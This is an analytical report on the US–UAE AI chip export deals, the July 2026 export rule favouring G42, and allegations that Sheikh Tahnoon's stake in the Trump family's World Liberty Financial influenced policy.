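The UAE Embassy says MGX and G42 lead most of the AI projects. MGX joined the consortium that bought Aligned Data Centers at a valuation of about $40 billion, bought 51% of the chip business Altera with Silver Lake, and took 15% of TikTok's new American company. These deals are mostly purchases of existing businesses, and a fund set up to invest in AI would probably have pursued several of them without the pledge.

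### From the May 2025 agreement to the first deliveries

The Commerce Department announced the end of Biden's cap on 13 May 2025. Later that week, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the UAE signed an AI agreement. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to prevent anyone from diverting American technology. According to the White House, it also promised to "invest in, build, or finance" data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Because financing counts, a share in an American data-centre fund might be enough to meet that promise.

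The White House summary does not specify the number of chips. Press reports that month, citing unnamed sources, described a preliminary deal for about 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, or 100,000, and American companies operating in the UAE would get the rest.

Many of the chips were meant for a new campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building. Microsoft and OpenAI are among the companies interested in using the campus.

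The first approval for G42 took six months and followed disputes among American officials over the risks. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for the company. Otaiba said in February 2026 that deliveries should begin in March "under strict compliance and security protocols", according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Exports and Investments Surge as U.A.E. Delivers on Promises*. The first chips had arrived by May, The National (2026) reported.

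| Date | Stage | Chips for G42 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Preliminary agreement, per press reports | About 100,000 a year |
| November 2025 | Commerce Department approval | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent |
| By May 2026 | Delivered | "First few shipments"; no number published |
| July 2026 | BIS rule | No numerical limit, until 6 April 2027 |

A year after the agreement, G42 had approval for about a third of one year's reported allocation and had received an unknown share of the approved chips. The comparison is rough because the reports from May did not specify which chip the allocation was measured in. It also leaves out American companies such as Microsoft, which had its own licences.

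Construction of the campus has been slower than the announcements suggested. G42 had nearly finished the first 200 megawatts in May 2026, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council. In June, the embassy expected 500 megawatts by the end of the year. In late October, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still "expected to operate in 2026", according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

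### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS replaced case-by-case approval with a list. The Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, moves the UAE into Country Group A:5, the export category for close American allies such as Japan, South Korea and much of Europe. This makes it easier for the Emirati government and approved companies to buy military equipment, satellites and other sensitive goods. It also removes some restrictions on American help for the country's drone programmes.

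The UAE got slightly less favourable treatment on AI chips than those allies did. BIS does not generally enforce its licence requirement for advanced chips sent to A:5 countries, but it kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted certain buyers. All UAE government agencies are exempt, including the defence ministry and the armed forces. So are G42 and Core42, along with eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

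MGX is not on the list and still needs licences, but BIS says that it "intends to favorably review" applications involving the firm. Every Emirati company that the rule names is therefore either chaired by Tahnoon or a subsidiary of a company he chairs. State-owned companies do not share the government's exemption, so Mubadala or the state oil company would have to apply for approval. Tahnoon's companies got a head start over other Emirati buyers, including wholly state-owned ones.

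The rule doesn't mention the 500,000 chips or G42's one-fifth share, and it sets no limit on quantity. It also doesn't make anyone's approval depend on the UAE's matching investments. On the day the rule took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) said the UAE had "reaffirmed" its promise to make those investments, but gave no amount.

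Under the regulation, G42 and Core42's exemption expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In its explanation of the rule, BIS says the companies must apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. If they apply, the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

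### The official reasons and the security objections

BIS gave military and commercial reasons for the change. The UAE has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since September 2024, and it "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. BIS did not say what that role was. It also cited the UAE's importance as a trading hub, its investments in the United States and its improving export controls.

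The UAE's role as a trading hub is also one of the main security worries. Goods from all over the world pass through Emirati ports, and the Federal Register notice itself says that "illicit procurement networks" might exploit the country's new status. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE to watch for this. But when G42 needed a licence, American officials could limit the number of chips and refuse a shipment before it left. Under the exemption, they have to catch a problem through records, inspections or intelligence after the chips have reached Abu Dhabi.

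The exemption does not override separate bans on dangerous uses and users, so G42 could not lawfully pass chips to a blacklisted Chinese company. However, the rule does not mention remote access, and a Chinese customer could try to rent computing power remotely. Preventing this depends heavily on the May 2025 agreement and G42's own promises, which is a concern given the earlier intelligence about G42's technology reaching China's military.

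The war gave Washington a reason to reward the UAE, but it also brought Iranian attacks on the country, and a five-gigawatt campus would be a large and valuable target. Democrats in Congress separately object that Tahnoon's crypto investment influenced the chip decisions.

Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some commentary on the rule "inaccurate" and argued that the new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). His argument has some merit. If the UAE can get all the American chips it wants, it has less reason to go back to Huawei and more to lose if Washington catches it cheating. The argument is strongest while the exemption is temporary, because BIS can let it lapse without proving a violation.

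### Could G42 become an American company?

In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). Al Bayan's summary names no buyers and does not say whether they would get a majority. Microsoft and Silver Lake already own part of G42, but the company does not publish how much each shareholder owns, so it is unclear how much more Americans would have to buy to hold a majority.

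It is also unclear whether they would need to. The rule does not define "U.S. companies", but its list of American firms uses the term "U.S.-headquartered", which suggests that location might be enough. If so, G42 could move its headquarters to the United States and keep its owners and chairman. Tahnoon would then give up very little, although American courts and regulators would have more power over the company.

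Majority American ownership could weaken his control much more, but the effect would depend mainly on who could appoint the board and the chief executive. If the new investors got ordinary voting shares, they could elect the board and replace him as chairman. He could stay in charge if they got shares with few votes or agreed to let Abu Dhabi appoint most of the directors.

American owners could stop Tahnoon from chairing G42 and running it directly, but they would have a hard time running it against his wishes. The company's data centres are in Abu Dhabi, the emirate's government is a major customer, and he chairs the council that sets AI policy there. He would also keep MGX.

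He may not have to sell. G42 can let the April deadline pass and apply to stay on the list, and the Trump administration could approve the application within weeks.

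## The World Liberty stake and the dispute over his combined roles

Journalists were writing about Tahnoon's mix of security and business posts years before it became the subject of a political dispute in the United States. In January 2021 the Financial Times called him "the Abu Dhabi royal at the nexus of UAE business and national security". Its main finding was that he chaired a state holding company, the country's largest bank and two conglomerates while serving as national security adviser. Commentary in ThePrint, from before Sheikh Mohamed became president, presented this as Sheikh Mohamed's own choice as ruler. In that account, he needed help running an ambitious small state and gave Tahnoon both the most sensitive foreign-policy work and a large business portfolio.

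By 2025, press coverage of Tahnoon focused on AI. On 14 January, WIRED described him as a spymaster who controlled $1.5 trillion and wanted to use it to dominate the technology. The Wall Street Journal's coverage early that year concentrated on the advanced chips he needed from Washington, which Biden had largely denied him. Two days after the WIRED article appeared, Tahnoon's representatives signed a contract with Donald Trump's family business, but the public did not learn of it for a year.

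### The 49% stake

The Trump family founded World Liberty Financial in 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, a property developer and old friend of Donald Trump. That November, Trump named Witkoff his envoy to the Middle East. On 16 January 2025, four days before the inauguration, a company called Aryam Investment 1 agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. Eric Trump, the president's son, signed for the sellers. The Wall Street Journal first reported the deal at the end of January 2026, citing company documents and people familiar with it, and named Tahnoon as Aryam's backer.

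EnterpriseAM's *Tahnoon-linked entity quietly buys into Trump-linked US crypto venture* reports that World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, then confirmed to the New York Times that the sale had taken place. The deal itself is therefore not in dispute, but the details of who got the money come from the documents the Journal saw.

Half of the price, $250 million, was due up front. Of that, $187 million went to Trump family entities, and at least $31 million was set to go to entities linked to the Witkoffs, according to Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026). *UAE 'spy sheikh' invested in Trump-linked firm days before US president's inauguration* (2026), a summary of the Journal's report, adds that another $31 million went to an entity tied to two other founders, Zak Folkman and Chase Herro.

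Those three sums add up to $249 million. If they all came out of the first instalment, the founders kept almost all of it, leaving the company very little. That would be hard to reconcile with Wachsman's defence, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026), that World Liberty was "raising capital" like any other private company.

It is also unclear what Aryam was buying. The price valued World Liberty at about $1 billion. The company had no products at the time, and Aryam got no rights to its WLFI token, according to Ledger Insights' *Trump linked crypto venture World Liberty sold 49% stake*. Sales of that token were the company's main source of money. In January 2025, World Liberty's most valuable asset was its connection to the incoming president, although investors do sometimes pay a lot for a young company with famous founders,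 and this one has since grown.

The deal gave Aryam two of the five seats on World Liberty's board. According to Senate Banking Democrats, they went to Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, and Martin Edelman, its general counsel. Xiao therefore sat on the board with Eric Trump and Witkoff's son Zach while G42 was seeking American chips. A third G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's chief strategic advisor while keeping his job at G42.

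Tahnoon and co-investors now also hold 49% of the holding company that World Liberty set up to get a bank charter, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026), which cites another Journal article. A few weeks earlier, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US banking regulator, had given the proposed trust bank preliminary approval.

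### MGX, Binance and USD1

MGX, the investment firm that Tahnoon chairs, announced in March 2025 that it would invest $2 billion in Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Later that month, World Liberty announced USD1, a stablecoin (a digital token meant to hold the value of one dollar). At a Dubai conference in May, Zach Witkoff revealed that MGX would pay for its Binance stake in USD1, according to New York Times articles reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The New York Times*.

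World Liberty makes money from the payment by investing the dollars it receives for its tokens. A buyer pays $2 billion for two billion tokens, and World Liberty holds the money in reserve in safe assets such as government debt. The tokens pay their holder no interest, so World Liberty keeps what the reserves earn. MGX passed its tokens to Binance, and the income continues as long as Binance holds them instead of redeeming them for dollars. At a 4% yield, $2 billion earns $80 million a year. Senate Banking Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that the Trump family would get about $30 million of that.

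Binance still held more than $2 billion of USD1 in July 2025. Only $127 million of the coin had been in circulation before the deal, so for a while nearly all of World Liberty's stablecoin business depended on one customer, Binance, not redeeming its coins. By August 2026 USD1 had grown to $4 billion.

MGX said it had compared several stablecoins on business suitability, the assets behind them and their compliance history, and chose USD1 "on this basis". But USD1 was only weeks old, so it had little compliance history to compare. When MGX gave that explanation in September 2025, the public did not know that its chairman was backing Aryam, which held 49% of the company that issued the coin. If Aryam shares in the income in proportion to its stake, it gets about $39 million a year at that 4% yield. MGX lost nothing obvious by using USD1, because it would have paid Binance $2 billion in any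 currency. But MGX manages state money, and its choice of currency helped a company in which its chairman had a personal interest.

Binance also wanted things from the U.S. government. It had pleaded guilty in 2023 over its anti-money-laundering controls, and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, had served four months in prison and was seeking a pardon. According to Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, Binance also wrote the basic code for USD1.

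### Who negotiated the chip agreement

The Times investigation of September 2025 drew on correspondence and interviews with more than 75 people, many of them unnamed. It found that some people were involved in both the USD1 deal and the chip talks at the same time.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, was the main American negotiator. He argued that data centres around the world should run on American chips, and that sales to the Gulf should be almost unlimited as long as there were safeguards. He was still working at his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, whose early investors included ADIA, the fund Tahnoon now chairs. A Craft spokeswoman called the Emirati share "tiny". The White House gave Sacks an ethics waiver on 31 March 2025, less than two weeks after Tahnoon announced that they had met.

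Steve Witkoff's role is disputed. Four administration officials told the Times that colleagues saw him as a valuable ally of the UAE because Trump listened to him. Two people said he told senior officials it was vital to finish the deal before Trump's trip to the region. The White House said he was "briefed" but "did not participate". US ethics rules bar officials from participating in matters that could benefit them or their families. Witkoff still had a financial interest in World Liberty in August 2025, three months after the company said he was fully divesting.

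The leading objector was David Feith, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, who wanted to restrict foreign access to the most advanced chips for at least a year. In early April, Trump fired him and five colleagues after meeting Laura Loomer, a right-wing activist. Loomer said her objection to Feith was partly about his father's politics and had nothing to do with chips. Other officials, whom the Times did not name, wanted the UAE to promise in advance to cancel military exercises with China or stop sharing technology with Chinese companies. Sacks replied that more demands could prevent a deal and that security issues could be settled in later talks.

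In early May, American negotiators received a new proposal that raised the number of chips for the UAE from about 100,000 a year to about 500,000. Zach Witkoff announced the USD1 deal at about the same time, and the two governments reached their agreement within two weeks.

The Times wrote of the Binance payment and the chips that there was "no evidence that one deal was explicitly offered in return for the other", though it called the combination "extraordinary". It published this four months before the 49% stake, a larger and earlier deal, became public, so its assessment did not cover the stake. Later accounts of the stake don't describe an explicit bargain either.

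### Did the money buy policy?

Senate Banking Democrats list ten policy actions since the inauguration that benefited the UAE, and say the actions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. Most of the actions have another plausible explanation.

| Date | Action | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Foreign investment committee clears G42's stake in Cerebras | The review began the previous September |
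| 8 May 2025 | Treasury announces a fast track for foreign investors | The UAE lobbied for it, but investors from other countries benefit too |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce drops Biden's caps on chip exports | The caps applied to many countries |
| 13 May 2025 | State Department approves $1.4 billion in arms sales | The UAE was already a Major Defense Partner |
| 14 May 2025 | Preliminary deal on 500,000 chips a year | Strategy toward China, and the $1.4 trillion pledge |
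| 29 May 2025 | Securities regulator drops its case against Binance | It eased off on most of its crypto cases |
| 22 October 2025 | Trump pardons Zhao | Trump had already pardoned another crypto entrepreneur |
| 19 November 2025 | Commerce approves 35,000 chips for G42 | The same statement covered Saudi Arabia |
| 22 January 2026 | MGX gets 15% of TikTok's American company | A 2024 law required a sale, and other investors joined |
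| 23 February 2026 | G42 announces a role in a State Department chip-security programme | The announcement was the company's own |

The list is weakest where a policy applied to everyone. Trump would probably have scrapped Biden's chip caps even if Tahnoon had no connection to World Liberty, since Nvidia and much of the technology industry wanted them gone. The Times found that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator in the Binance case, had backed off in more than 60% of the crypto cases it inherited. It found no sign that Trump had pressed the agency to go easy on particular firms, but it also found that the agency had backed off in every case against a firm with known Trump ties.

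The pardon is harder to explain as general policy because it helped one man, whose company then held the tokens that earned the Trumps money. The earlier crypto pardon is only weak evidence of a general policy because it went to Arthur Hayes, an investor in another of World Liberty's business partners.

The fivefold increase in chips matters most for AI. Sacks justified it on strategic grounds, arguing that if America did not supply the Gulf, China would, and Gulf money would pay for Chinese AI. Many people with no stake in World Liberty agreed. Phenomenal World's *The Arab monarchies turn to Silicon Valley* (2026) notes that Saudi Arabia also won access to Nvidia's most advanced chips on the same trip, after pledging up to $1 trillion of investment. It describes Trump's Gulf policy as aimed at both self-enrichment and the dominance of American firms. That seems the most realistic reading,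 and it makes the charge difficult to test, because a policy with both aims would look the same from outside as a policy with only one.

The Democrats' list predates the July 2026 export rule, which let G42 buy chips without a licence and gave Tahnoon more than most of the listed items did. But by then the Commerce Department could also cite the UAE's help in the Iran war as a reason for the rule.

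The stake came before all ten decisions, so the president's family had a financial tie to Tahnoon throughout, but the timing does not show what officials would have done without that tie. Some of the coincidences are also weaker evidence than they appear. On 21 January 2025, five days after Aryam signed, Trump announced a $500 billion data-centre project with MGX among the investors. OpenAI and SoftBank, which led the project, can hardly have recruited a major investor in that time.

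The results don't look like those of a completed deal either. The UAE asked for American approval of a chip factory on its territory and did not get it, and G42's first licence came slowly and covered fewer chips than the Emiratis had hoped for. But a stake like this can influence policy without any deal, because officials may know what would please the president's family and act on it unprompted.

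### The denials

World Liberty issued the most sweeping denial. Its spokesman told Fortune that any claim of a link to the chip decisions was "100% false" (Weiss, 2026, *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*). The White House said there were "no conflicts of interest" because the president's assets were in a trust managed by his children. But Trump still benefits from the trust, according to the Times, so his children's management doesn't stop him from profiting from the business. When asked about the USD1 deal in May 2025, Trump said "I don't know anything about" it, according to the newspaper's *5 Takeaways From The Times’s Investigation Into 2 Giant Deals Involving Trump* (2025).

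White House counsel David Warrington said Witkoff complied with ethics rules and took no part in official matters that could affect his finances. A person close to Witkoff told The Philadelphia Inquirer that his children ran World Liberty and he had "nothing to do with it". The rules also cover relatives' interests, so his children's role doesn't settle the ethics question.

The Emirati side's fullest answer came from an unnamed person familiar with Tahnoon's investment, who said that Tahnoon and his team had studied World Liberty's plans for "a number of months", that he had a few co-investors, that the money did not come from G42, and that nobody had discussed the investment with Trump. World Liberty was only about four months old when Aryam signed, so the review must have been short or have started almost as soon as the company was founded. The denial covers only Trump, not Witkoff, who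 visited the UAE in December 2024, about a week before the Aryam companies were formed. A person briefed on the trip told the Times that Witkoff met Tahnoon during it, but the White House says he did not.

### The inquiries in Congress

Since the Times investigation, Democrats have been trying to get internal messages that could show whether anyone connected the investment to the chips. In September 2025, senators asked the inspectors general of the Commerce and State departments to investigate. Senators Warren and Murphy later wrote to the White House and the government ethics office about Witkoff's financial disclosures, calling him "a chief architect" of the chip deal. After the Journal revealed the stake, Representative Ro Khanna opened his own inquiry in February 2026. In June, the Senate Banking Committee's Democrats issued their report and called for hearings, but Republicans had the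 power to decide whether to hold them.

On 18 November 2026, two weeks after the midterm elections, Oversight Democrats (2026) wrote to Donald Trump Jr. and told him to preserve all records about his business ventures, including World Liberty. They promised oversight in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Their letter does not mention Tahnoon or the UAE, but World Liberty's records would presumably include its dealings with Aryam. A House majority can issue subpoenas, which the minority cannot, though records in Abu Dhabi will be much harder to reach.

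### The case for one man holding the posts

Tahnoon's defenders can point out that a small, rich and exposed country has good reasons to treat business as part of its security, and that its national security adviser therefore needs to understand more than the military. Spear's traces IHC, the conglomerate Tahnoon chairs, to a fish farm. When the UAE bought French fighter jets in 1998, the sellers had to invest in its civilian economy, and some of the money went into aquaculture to make the food supply more secure.

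Combining the roles also saves time and gives foreign governments one person to deal with. American officials benefited from this when they wanted Huawei equipment out of G42. According to EnterpriseAM's *Abu Dhabi’s USD 1.5 tn dealmaker is in the spotlight*, Tahnoon became an important intermediary with Iran in 2026 while overseeing the funds and companies that a longer conflict would hurt. He could speak for the security services and knew firsthand what was at stake for the economy.

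The drawback is that so much depends on a few people. In a paper on how Abu Dhabi makes foreign policy, Chatham House counted four of Sheikh Mohamed's full brothers among his most prominent advisers. Tahnoon has limited time to divide among Iran, chip security and the accounts of half a dozen institutions. Subordinates who see a conflict between two of his jobs have to raise it with him, or bypass him and go to his brother.

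Custom is also a fair defence of Tahnoon. The ruling family's money and the state's have always overlapped in Gulf monarchies, so a prince who invests while in office breaks no local norm, and Tahnoon has no evident duty under Emirati custom to keep his investments apart from his diplomacy. Zach Witkoff told his Dubai audience that "we really need to take a page out of His Highness's" book. But custom is a much weaker defence of the Americans, because Steve Witkoff was working under US ethics rules, which applied to his family's business with Tahnoon whatever the custom was in Abu Dhabi.
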